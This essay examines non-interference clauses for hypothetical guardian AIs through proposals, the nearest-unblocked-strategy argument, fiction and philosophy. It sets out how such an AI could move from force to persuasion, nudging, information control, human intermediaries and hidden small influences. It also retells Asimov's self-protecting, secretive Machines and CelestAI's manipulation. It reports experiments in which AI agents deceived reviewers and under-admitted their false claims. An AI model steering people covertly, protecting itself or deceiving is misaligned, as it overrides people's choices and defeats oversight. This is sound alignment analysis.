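# Non-interference clauses for guardian AI and the indirect influence they leave open

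## Guardian AI, non-interference clauses and the nearest unblocked strategy

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any person or government, with a limited mandate to prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave people to run their own affairs. The proposal goes back at least to 2001, and the worry behind it has changed little since. Technology keeps making it easier to kill a great many people, for example through an engineered virus or a badly designed second AI, and police forces and treaties may be too slow to prevent this. An AI powerful enough to prevent it would also be powerful enough to rule people. People who propose guardians therefore tend to add a non-interference clause to the mandate, which forbids the guardian to coerce people or interfere with them.

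A guardian AI that is forbidden to force people can still argue with them, pay them, arrange their choices or decide what they get to read. If its goal rewards changes in what people do, it has a reason to use these methods, and it may use them so well that the result is hard to distinguish from that of force. The problem is whether, and how, the clause can be worded to prevent this.

### The Sysop

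Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an early, detailed version of the idea, the Sysop, named after the system operators who run shared computers. The book starts from a self-improving AI that quickly becomes superintelligent and so holds, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world, whether or not anybody wanted that. The main open question is what it does with the power. In the Sysop Scenario, it becomes the operating system for all the matter in human space. Each person holds a share of matter, roughly as a program holds a partition of memory, and the system refuses any operation that would break into another person's share. Nobody can kill, harm or alter another person without explicit permission. Inside their own share, people keep what Yudkowsky calls "total local freedom".

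A footnote describes how this might feel to someone who dislikes even the appearance of interference. They can do whatever they like with the matter they control, but if they try to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky thought the picture childish but kept it to make the point that a being with unlimited power need not meddle. On his account, people assume otherwise because humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, and an AI would not share that evolutionary history.

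Yudkowsky argues for one operating system for everybody, the Sysop, by pointing to two problems with the alternative, in which each early superintelligence founds its own realm with its own rules. First, as new superintelligences keep appearing, one will eventually be an aggressor. Second, if the realms have perfect defences, so that aggression fails, nobody can rescue the inhabitants of a realm whose rulers create minds in order to torture them. A Sysop underneath all the realms would deal with both problems. Because these reasons concern consequences, Yudkowsky treats the scenario as a means that a well-designed AI should drop if the facts turn out differently. A 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, likewise says that nobody programs a Sysop as such, and that a friendly superintelligence would give up the role if it found that the role no longer served its purpose.

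Respect for each individual's will stays fixed, under the name "volition-based Friendliness". It has a negative side (cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and try to do something about them where they occur) and a positive side (try to fulfil people's requests). The negative side is a non-interference clause, and its reach depends on what counts as "alteration". Rewriting somebody's brain without permission plainly does, but a conversation changes the brain too, and the scenario leaves open whether a superintelligence that talks a person out of a plan has altered that person. Yudkowsky noticed a gap of this kind. When he quotes a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* in which "intervention without consent became impossible", he inserts "defined how?" after "consent". He treats such matters as fine detail. Elsewhere in the book, in a discussion of AIs at roughly human level,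 he counts it as a benefit that friendly AIs would sway society towards altruism and political debate towards lack of bias, so he seems not to have seen that sort of influence as interference.

In December 2001, in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky told a mailing list to "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked". He abandoned his own scenario more out of exasperation than because of a new argument, since he thought nothing else in his position depended on it. Another post in the thread gives the best short defence of the idea, which is that a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around can be as solid a safeguard as making interference physically impossible. That may be true of a superintelligence that is indifferent to what people do, but a guardian with a mandate to prevent catastrophes is not indifferent, because some of what people do directly affects its goal.

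### The AI Nanny and later guardians

The other main proposal is more modest about the machine and more explicit about its instructions. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a temporary guardian, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would hold off the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world, until humanity had worked out what kind of Singularity it wanted. Goertzel argues that nobody can practicably halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage, and that human institutions will fall behind in monitoring them. An AI Nanny, he thinks, is also a much easier thing to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity. The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots. Its preprogrammed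 goals would include four mandates and three inhibitions:

- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods such as food, water and housing;
- a mandate to stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals;
- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals;
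- a strong inhibition against modifying those goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own general intelligence;
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance.

Nothing on the list forbids interference as such, though the item about majority opposition comes closest. The third mandate requires the Nanny to change what people do, because it cannot prevent a technology without somehow getting its developers to stop. Goertzel also specifies that the Nanny takes whatever actions it calculates will best achieve its goals. A non-interference clause is hard to write for an AI that is instructed to get a result and is free to search for the best way of getting it.

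Goertzel acknowledges the proposal's weak points. To the objection that nobody can state such goals precisely, he replies that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and that the Nanny's open-mindedness is meant to help, though it might misread the instruction to be open-minded too. To the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw after launch and be unable to undo it, he answers only "Oops." LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also object that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully friendly AI. If so, the Nanny loses its main advantage, which was being easier to build. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the journal version of Goertzel's proposal, also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

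Later guardians mostly have narrower jobs. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark, two of which include a guardian. The Gatekeeper interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another superintelligence. The Protector God maximizes human happiness, hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. That feeling is much easier to preserve than actual control, and a clause that protected only the feeling would permit any influence people failed to notice.

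Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, revived the idea as a possible centrepiece for a treaty between the United States and China. This artificial superintelligence (ASI) would keep the peace between states, stop large-scale bioterrorism and prevent the rise of rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary crime to governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would announce that the invasion would fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman also sketches a milder version for a world in which states refuse to hand over the necessary forces. There, the night watchman prevents wars through diplomacy and other soft power, so the proposal itself includes an option that replaces force with influence. One reader noted that a night watchman might also have to block AI-made propaganda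 between the great powers, and that telling legitimate from illegitimate influence looks more ambiguous than its other duties. The same ambiguity would affect any rule about the night watchman's own diplomacy.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by Yudkowsky on a website about AI alignment, gives the general reason to expect trouble from such clauses. Suppose an AI's decision rule ranks option X highest, and its programmers dislike X and patch the rule with a penalty that covers it. The option that now ranks highest may well be the one most like X that escapes the penalty.

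Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers make it more capable, which gives it new options. The example assumes that the programmers can read each plan in time and can still edit the goal.

| Plan the AI arrives at | What the programmers then penalize |
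|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Any event in which the AI administers heroin (a penalty of 100 units of utility) |
| Give people cocaine instead | Each drug on the current schedule of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that is not on the schedule | Forcible administration of any psychoactive drug by the AI |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Forcible administration by machines in general |
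| Pay humans to administer heroin | Any involuntary administration of happiness-producing drugs, by humans or AIs, with room left for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily | Persuasion of humans by AIs to use drugs |

After the last patch, the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable until nobody can edit it against its will. Then it finds that it can adjust human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

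The AI has a utility function Uᵢ in round i, and its best attainable option is Xᵢ. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ that covers what they dislike about Xᵢ, which gives a new function Uᵢ₊₁. The best option under Uᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable for a while. When the set of available options grows, the best option becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ. This happens because the penalty removed the top of the ranking and left the rest as it was. It doesn't require malice, and an earlier wording of the article on LessWrong stresses that the AI is not secretly an evil genie that wants the forbidden thing.

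For guardians, the fifth and sixth plans matter most. In the earlier plans, the AI acts on people by force, directly or through a machine. Once the programmers have blocked its own use of force, it turns to paying people and then to persuading them. The programmers first banned the crudest methods, as most people would, and each ban moved the search towards methods that look more like ordinary social life and are harder to forbid. A penalty on persuading people to use drugs is easy enough to accept, but a penalty on all persuasion would rule out most of what anyone might want from a helpful AI.

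The argument has three preconditions, and without them it has little force.

The AI must search for options by their consequences, or by a similar criterion, so that any reason for choosing X is also a reason for choosing similar options. Goertzel's Nanny meets this condition by design.

The nearest unblocked strategy problem arises only in rich domains. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is strategically almost the same. No one can check all the chemicals and tricks that do roughly what heroin does, and there are at least as many ways to change a human decision.

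Finally, the AI must lack a complete specification of what its designers value. Chess is rich too, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to patch it to make it play well. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a poor early program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge instead. A guardian AI would avoid this condition only if its designers could say exactly which influences respect people's freedom, in which case they would hardly need the clause.

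People see what a prohibition is for after two or three examples, but Yudkowsky argues that an AI might not pick up the general idea from a few patches, because human concepts compress a great deal. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has an enormously complicated shape, and "interferes with people" is presumably no simpler. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, considers the more hopeful possibility that an AI trained on enough example patches might infer restrictions nobody had given it. It also raises the question of whether such an AI might instead learn to manipulate the human who supplies the examples.

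Arbital compares all this to people who obey the letter of the law: when a legislature outlaws a profitable scheme, a close relative of the scheme often appears just outside the statute. The comparison shows that the pattern occurs among some goal-seeking agents, though Yudkowsky concedes that law-abiding humans are a poor model of an algorithm. The article recommends turning the rule round, so that the AI works only within a list of approved strategies and never within the set of everything conceivable minus a list of bans. For a guardian that is easier to recommend than to do. "Talk to people" would probably be on anybody's list of approved strategies, and talking is one of the methods in dispute. (Paul Christiano, in a comment on the article, accepted most of the argument and doubted that reasonable people would build such an AI in the first place.)

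### One hundred laboratories

Stating the problem exactly requires defining four terms. Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind with reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to reason. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing options or much changing how difficult or expensive they are.

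Suppose 100 laboratories are each deciding whether to run a lawful but risky experiment. Left alone, 60 of them would run it. A guardian AI gets a higher score when fewer laboratories run the experiment, and its non-interference clause reads "do not coerce".

Suppose, to use invented figures, that threats would bring the number down from 60 to 5, and that the best campaign of persuasion would bring it down to 12. Without the clause, the guardian would use threats. The clause makes it use persuasion instead, which still changes 48 of the 55 decisions that threats would have changed. This is substitution, in which a permitted way of changing what people do replaces a forbidden one and has much the same result. It is disputed whether those 48 laboratories have lost anything, since on one view they have merely heard a good argument. The guardian's incentive is not disputed. The clause forbids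 coercion but attaches no value to leaving the laboratories alone, so leaving them alone scores worse than any permitted act that changes even one decision in the right direction.

Persuasion is only one of six indirect methods, and the guardian has at least one move under each.

- Persuasion: it writes to each laboratory's director with true evidence about the risk, and fits the argument to what it knows of that director's temper and past decisions.
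- Nudging: it runs the shared booking system for equipment, and sets the form so that "postpone" is already ticked.
- Incentives: it offers free computing time to any laboratory that picks a different project.
- Information control: it operates the search tool that the laboratories use to read the literature, and ranks reports of accidents above reports of success.
- Human intermediaries: it briefs an insurer, two funders and a few admired scientists, who then raise the matter with the laboratories of their own accord. The laboratories never hear from the guardian.
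- Accumulation of small influences: it does nothing that anyone would notice. If each laboratory starts with a 60 per cent chance of running the experiment, and each of 400 tiny adjustments to wording, timing and scheduling lowers that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance ends at 20 per cent, and about 20 laboratories go ahead.

None of these six cases involves force or threats, and a guardian that did all six could truthfully report that it had kept to its clause. Some of the moves seem harmless, especially the letter with true evidence, while others seem much less so. A clause that forbade all of them would also forbid the guardian from warning a laboratory about a danger the laboratory had overlooked.

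There are four views on how to word the clause. The first is that it should ban named means, such as force, threats and lies, and leave persuasion free. The second is that it should ban the effect, a change in what people decide, whatever the method. The third is that it should allow influence only when the guardian exercises it in a certain way, for example openly and through reasons. The fourth is that no wording will work for long while the guardian still gains from influencing people. These views disagree on several questions, including whether people stay free when a far more capable mind persuades them, when an offer becomes a threat, and what the number 60 measures once a guardian is part of the world in which the laboratories decide.

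## Fictional machines that steer humanity for its own good

Science-fiction writers described guardians with badly worded instructions half a century before Yudkowsky's Sysop. Their stories work as thought experiments because an author has to decide what the machine is told to do, how it does it, and how much the people around it find out. A reader can then look for the words in the instruction that allowed the outcome.

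### A mandate to guard people from harm

In Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands", small black robots that call themselves humanoids follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They arrive in the town of Two Rivers and offer their services for free. They soon replace the police officers and bank tellers, and they ruin the main character, Underhill, who sells an older and less intelligent kind of robot. From then on, nobody may do anything that might be dangerous. The humanoids scrutinize every human action, prohibit suicide, and lobotomize people who resist to make them happy.

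The humanoids use force only late in this story. They first enter the town through an incentive, a free offer, and start forbidding things once they hold the jobs that keep the town running. A ban on force would have prohibited the lobotomies but not the offer that put the humanoids in a position to perform them.

The humanoids tell everyone what their directive is, so secrecy plays no part either. The directive's wording is enough to cause the trouble. It sets no lower limit on "harm", so any risk at all is a reason to step in, and it doesn't settle what happens when a man orders the humanoids to leave him alone and they calculate that he would be safer if they stayed. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet. He designed them so that no human could exploit them, which means he cannot correct them himself. He tries to destroy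 them and fails. After they operate on him, he remembers nothing of his former life and says he is happy.

Williamson presents all this as loss. In a 1991 interview he connected the story with the atomic bomb and the fear that well-meant inventions might end in disaster. He also connected it with his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother, terrified of the surroundings, kept him too long in a crib. He had felt overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them. The magazine editor John W. Campbell wanted a different ending for the novel-length version, in which psychic powers defeat the robots. In a 2024 essay, the science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg called the original "probably the best story ever written about robots" and suggested that Elon Musk's Optimus robot was bringing the humanoids into existence, including their worst drawbacks.

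### Advisers that cannot enforce their advice

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), computers called the Machines manage the world economy of 2052 by giving instructions to human executives, but they cannot force the executives to obey. Of all the machines in these stories, they are the closest to a guardian AI bound by a clause against coercion.

The world's head of government, Stephen Byerley, is worried about some small failures. World Steel has produced too much, the mercury mines at Almaden have produced too little, and the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule. Members of the Society for Humanity, which wants to get rid of the Machines, are involved in one case after another. Byerley concludes that they are ignoring correct advice in order to discredit the Machines.

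Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, argues that he has it backwards. Every act of disobedience becomes part of the data for the next problem, so a Machine can learn how far an executive strays from its advice and allow for it. To use invented figures, if a director always orders a tenth less than the Machine recommends, and the right amount is 90 tons, the Machine recommends 100. Disobedience should therefore do no damage. Calvin reasons that the Machines intended any damage that does occur, and that its victims are the people who threaten them. One member of the Society loses his factory and finds another job in which he can do no harm, and a company linked to the Society loses control of Almaden.

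Calvin derives this conduct from the Machines' governing rule. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Since the Machines work for everybody at once, Calvin thinks that for them the law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity, and that the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines, so they must protect themselves first, for humanity's sake. The words "through inaction" turn a ban on harm into an order to intervene, so the Machines would break the law by leaving their opponents alone. The change from "a human being" to "humanity" lets them accept a small injury to a few people in exchange for a benefit to all.

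The same law explains the secrecy. Knowing that the Machines were directing their future would also harm people, by making them unhappy and hurting their pride. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it answered only that "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, and she agrees, but says her guess rests on a lifetime's experience with robots. Asimov also offers a more ordinary explanation for the Machines' errors, which Calvin never rebuts. An official named Mackenzie tells Byerley that it is a great mistake to think the Machine knows everything. Cotton buyers, for example, judge a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle, and since nobody knows exactly what they are testing, nobody can supply a Machine with the data. On this account, some of the errors are unintentional. An adviser that steers people by being slightly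 wrong on purpose looks, from outside, much like one that is sometimes wrong by mistake, which is a difficulty for any clause that relies on people noticing a breach.

Byerley calls the prospect horrible and Calvin calls it wonderful. The story ends there and, as a Deseret News (2026) essay observes, leaves the decision to the reader. In Calvin's favor, the human alternative in the story is openly coercive. Byerley proposed outlawing the Society and requiring an oath from every applicant for an executive or technical post, which he admits would mean giving up some basic civil liberties. Calvin also argues that humanity never had a say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a drought does not adjust itself when people try to escape it, whereas Calvin predicts that the Machines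 would hamper Byerley at every turn if he moved against the Society. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who also wrote a study of science fiction, praised the story's central theme as valuable for thinking about the future.

### Hidden help and human agents

Calvin's Machines hide because they have concluded that hiding is kinder, whereas the AI in the "protector god" scenario of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is designed to hide. Tegmark considers this AI otherwise similar to Goertzel's AI Nanny.

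Tegmark's AI intervenes through many "unnoticeably small nudges or miracles". It might give someone the idea for a useful technology during sleep, or avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone attributes to luck. Had it existed in the 1930s, Tegmark suggests, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. Killing someone goes beyond a nudge, but the rule that people must go on feeling in control allows it, since a stroke that looks natural does not disturb that feeling. The AI is also supposed to let people make their own decisions, though Tegmark qualifies this with "mostly".

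To stay hidden, Tegmark writes, the AI must let some preventable suffering happen, much as British codebreakers at Bletchley Park acted on only a fraction of the German submarine attacks they knew about in advance, to avoid revealing their secret. People also have to reinvent the AI's technology with the help of subtle hints, and the AI may hold back human progress so that nobody can detect it. A rule meant to protect people's sense of freedom would then give the AI a reason to limit what they can discover. Tegmark still presents the scenario largely as one in which the AI rescues humanity. He expects many people to like it because it resembles what monotheistic religions hope for, although some believers might object that humans are supposed to choose to do good.

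In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, vastly intelligent AIs called Minds oversee the Culture, an interstellar society without scarcity. Its diplomatic and espionage services often work through people when dealing with civilizations that do not share its outlook, which puts distance between the machines and the results. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the agent Diziet Sma recruits Cheradenine Zakalwe, a man born outside the Culture, to intervene in less advanced societies.

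Banks gives the Minds no equivalent of the First Law, so the novels contain no rule to check for loopholes. A reader could supply one, but "No Mind may use force against another society" would still let a Mind act through Zakalwe. The people he works among deal with a man and may have no way of telling who he works for. Whether a Mind would be responsible for what he does is a question more for moral philosophy and criminal law than for fiction.

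The steering in these books brings both rescue and loss. In *Excession* (1996), the Culture faces the Affront, an adversary whose systematic brutality horrifies it, and anyone who would leave such a society entirely alone has to think about its victims. *Use of Weapons* is written as a biography of the agent, and much of it concerns his attempts to come to terms with his past. A guardian that works through agents like him uses them as well as the people it is trying to influence.

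### An AI that needs consent

"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012) is a piece of fan fiction by a writer who goes by Iceman. According to its TV Tropes page, a programmer named Hanna builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*, and gives it the goal of satisfying everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI finds that it can do this far better if people move into the game permanently, by a process that copies the mind and destroys the body. Hanna's restrictions forbid it to coerce anyone into this and require it to get people's consent before uploading them or altering their minds.

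CelestAI therefore tries to get people's consent. It persuades David, who is lonely and unhappy, by focusing on his lack of success in dating. Lars, a businessman who has made money from the game, is harder to persuade. He visits one of CelestAI's centres and gets drunk on a single virtual beer, apparently because CelestAI has put a large amount of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. Meanwhile, the world outside gets worse as people with essential jobs leave for the game, and Lars's money buys less and less. When he complains that arranging events this way is coercion, CelestAI replies that it isn't under the definition in its program.

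The restrictions allow all this because of how they define two words. "Coerce" covers direct pressure but not arranged circumstances. "Consent" means saying the right words, and the person need not be informed or even sober. CelestAI also produces consent after the fact. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony, then asks CelestAI to change his mind so that he will enjoy it. He demands to know why it didn't set things up so that he would want the change, then realizes that it had. His case is a problem for any proposal to test a guardian's influence by asking people afterwards whether they approve.

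The rule does limit CelestAI, though, which never persuades the last man on Earth and leaves him alone until he dies. Then it takes the planet apart for computing material, since nothing left there counts as human under its definition.

CelestAI also does a guardian's work. It stops another AI that was about to release a plague designed to fix every human face in something like a smile. It deletes the copies of Hanna's research it can find online, and it persuades as many as it can of the programmers who know enough to build a rival to move into the game. CelestAI arrests no one, but its task is much the same as that of Goertzel's Nanny, which had a mandate to stop people from developing dangerous technology.

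According to TV Tropes, which classes the story as cosmic horror, Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety, and some fans needed to be told that it was not wish-fulfilment. In *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fandom, Gwern reports that readers split about evenly between utopia and a particularly horrifying dystopia, and that a typical reaction was that the game would be hell but still better than the present world. These readers had the same facts, but they seem to have disagreed about how much it matters that people were steered into a life they then enjoy.

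### What a story can establish

A story can show that a gap in a rule is conceivable with one coherent case in which a machine follows the rule's wording but brings about something the rule was meant to prevent. The case can be invented, like a counterexample in philosophy, but it matters how widely it applies. Iceman's story is a counterexample to a definition of consent that ignores drunkenness, and a competent lawyer would have written a better definition. The gap in Asimov's law is harder to close, because deleting "through inaction" would allow a Machine to let a famine happen without intervening.

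The stories also suggest that the breadth of a guardian's goal is one place to look for gaps. The humanoids, the Machines, the protector god and CelestAI all have goals that depend on how people's lives go, so almost anything people do gives them a reason to step in. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, by contrast, has only the job of preventing a second superintelligence, and would not even try to stop humanity from going extinct. A narrower goal gives a guardian fewer reasons to steer people, but also fewer reasons to protect them.

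No story can show that a real system would use the gap. Deseret News compares Asimov's fiction to a laboratory for ideas, and the comparison fits the set-up, but a writer also decides the results. CelestAI's persuasion works on Lars because Iceman decided that it would, and Calvin's Machines can make exact predictions of disobedience because the plot requires it. Writers also have a reason to prefer machines that misbehave, since a guardian that interpreted its clause broadly and stayed out of people's way would leave them little to write about. So the number of fictional guardians that go wrong is no guide to how often real ones would. Experiments on AI systems are needed to find out whether an AI barred from one method moves to the nearest permitted one.

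## The view that a clause should ban named means and leave persuasion free

The simplest clause for a guardian is a short list of things it may not do to people, such as "The guardian shall not use force, threats or deception." The guardian may still argue with people, or do anything else the list omits. People who favour this wording don't regard persuasion as a loophole. If a guardian writes to the 100 laboratories and 48 of them drop the experiment, these supporters would say the clause has worked, because the directors heard reasons and made up their own minds.

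### Mill's line between persuasion and compulsion

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. If an act would be bad only for the person himself, Mill thought others had good reason to argue with him, try to persuade him or even plead with him, but no right to force him or to punish him for ignoring them. He also allowed them to press advice on someone who never asked for it, so long as that person remains the final judge.

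In a passage on competition, Mill gives a list of forbidden means close to the clause's. Whoever wins a post in an overcrowded profession does so at the losers' expense. Even if the losers are much worse off, they have a grievance, and society steps in, only if the winner used "fraud or treachery, and force". A means-based clause applies the same test to a guardian, however large an effect the guardian has had.

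Mill also considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that he will fall, the bystander should warn him and let him decide whether the crossing is worth it. The director of a laboratory with a risky experiment usually faces only a risk of harm, and a guardian bound by the clause would, as Mill recommends, warn her and let her decide.

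Mill supports the clause only in part, though. He would in principle allow society to forbid an experiment that might kill outsiders, because he accepts compulsion to prevent harm to others. The clause uses his distinction between persuading and compelling, but it bars the guardian from compelling people even where he would let society do so.

In other ways the clause is less strict than Mill. He counted the "moral coercion of public opinion" as a kind of compulsion, alongside legal penalties. He also thought a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from a ban only in degree. A guardian that briefed admired scientists until the experiment became disreputable, or arranged a surcharge on the materials, would have used no force, threats or deception, but Mill might still have called this compulsion.

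Mill argued that people must be free to advise one another, but he was unsure whether this freedom should extend to advisers who profit from their advice, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He saw considerable force in the case for restricting them but declined to settle the question. A guardian earns no money from its letters, but its score rises with each laboratory that gives up, so it too has a stake in persuading them.

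### Why the clause binds the guardian's own acts

If the clause instead told the guardian to minimize the total amount of coercion in the world, it would permit the guardian to coerce people if doing so prevented more coercion elsewhere.

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew the distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of getting other people to respect the same limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example in which W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can stop W only by killing B, who is innocent. A side constraint against killing forbids A to kill B, even though one person would die instead of three. Nozick called the alternative view, that A should minimize the number of violations, a "utilitarianism of rights".

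Suppose that four of the 60 laboratories that plan to run the experiment each mean to threaten five smaller laboratories with the loss of shared materials unless they join in. That makes 20 acts of coercion, none of them by the guardian. It has four options (the figures are invented):

| What the guardian does | Coercion by the guardian | Coercion by laboratories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
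| Argues with the four laboratories, and two give way | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Threatens the four laboratories | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Threatens three suppliers, who then cut the four laboratories off | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A guardian told to minimize coercion threatens the three suppliers, who have done nothing wrong, because threatening the four laboratories would take one more threat. If the guardian is instead forbidden to coerce anyone, it argues with the laboratories, and ten threats that it could have prevented go ahead.

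Nozick's defence of accepting that result rests on the separateness of persons. Someone may accept a painful visit to the dentist to have less pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. The threats would harm the suppliers and benefit the small laboratories, and Nozick denies that there is any larger social being for whom the benefit could make up for the harm.

Critics find Nozick's side constraints paradoxical, since if coercion is bad, less of it should be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the paradox depends on two assumptions Nozick rejects, that an act is wrong because of its bad results and that bad results add up across different people. It still considers his positive argument suggestive rather than compelling. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) likewise finds no sustained justification for side constraints in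 Nozick's book. It tries to supply one by arguing from each person's prerogative not to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome to a ban on suppressing other people's use of that prerogative. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely".

Nozick left open whether a constraint may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and a guardian's sole purpose is to prevent catastrophes. If the clause has an exception for catastrophes, the guardian can invoke that exception in exactly the cases it was built to handle. Without an exception, the guardian may have to allow a catastrophe that a single threat would have prevented.

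A more practical reason to bind the guardian's own acts, which doesn't depend on Nozick's moral theory, is that a ban on its own threats doesn't require a forecast of other people's behavior. A guardian told to minimize coercion has to forecast how much coercion everybody else will commit, and people much less capable than the guardian cannot check that forecast. With billions of people in the world, the guardian would rarely have trouble finding some future coercion to justify a threat today.

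### What a list makes easy

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, lists several benefits of clear rules. They make a system's behavior easier to predict and violations easier to identify. They also reduce the need to trust the system's good sense and make it harder for outsiders to manipulate the system into behaving badly. The document says clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, which is surely true of a guardian AI.

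If a clause bans only named means, such as threats and false statements, an inspector who can read the guardian's letters to the laboratories can look for them without working out what each laboratory would otherwise have done. A director who gets a letter knows that the accident figures in it are supposed to be true and that the guardian will not punish her for ignoring it. The guardian can warn a laboratory about an overlooked danger without first asking whether the warning might change the laboratory's plans, as warnings are meant to do.

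Anthropic uses such rules sparingly. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation and following them rigidly can lead to poor outcomes. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic reserves bright lines, which it calls hard constraints, for a few especially high-stakes behaviours.

The company's rules for its customers include a good example of a clause that names the means it bans. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A new section on deceptive campaigns covers fake accounts and efforts to hide who is behind a message, whether the campaign is political or commercial. The European Union's AI Act instead ties its ban on manipulative techniques to their effect on behaviour.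 Deception is a comparatively easy case, however, since hardly anyone argues that honest campaigners need fake accounts.

### Defining the means for machines

A list is only as clear as the words on it. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had to define the relevant words precisely enough to score tens of thousands of conversations between AI agents. Work on human targets often sorts influence by how aware the target is of it and how much control the target keeps. Smith and colleagues doubted that these ideas carry over to AI targets and defined each method by its mechanism instead:

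- persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning;
- deception feeds the target false information;
- coercion threatens and imposes costs, so that the target complies in order to avoid them.

In three of their five test settings, one agent asked another to approve something it should have rejected: a product feature that broke privacy rules, a piece of code with a security flaw, or a scientific report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan. The researchers told the first agent to do whatever it took to win approval, but only by the method they assigned. The instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points, the instruction to persuade by 19, and the instruction to coerce by 6, compared with runs in which the agent only presented its request. Some of the rise may come from extra attempts, because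 an agent with one of these instructions could keep trying after a rejection.

The persuaders were told explicitly not to invent facts, but 57 per cent of their conversations in these settings contained a false claim, against 3.5 per cent at baseline. An instruction in a prompt is a weak way to impose a clause, so this is only weak evidence of how well a better-trained guardian would obey. The result is fairly encouraging on whether a clause can define what it bans, because another AI model, acting as grader, could find the breaches by comparing what the agent said with the documents in the scenario.

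The definition that made this possible has a gap, though, because it counted a claim as false only if it contradicted the documents. When agents had permission to deceive in the code review, most of the approvals they won without any claim being scored as false rested partly on claims they couldn't have known to be true, such as which traffic the company's servers would let through. The reviewer repeated these claims as fact, and the grader did not mark them false because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. If a guardian knows far more than its inspectors, it could make many such claims.

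Enforcing a ban on lies, rather than on all false statements, would also require evidence of what the speaker believed. Smith and colleagues asked the agents afterwards whether they had said anything they believed to be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged all of its false claims, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged only 18 per cent of its own. Either Claude believed many of its other false claims or it did not admit that it thought them false, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

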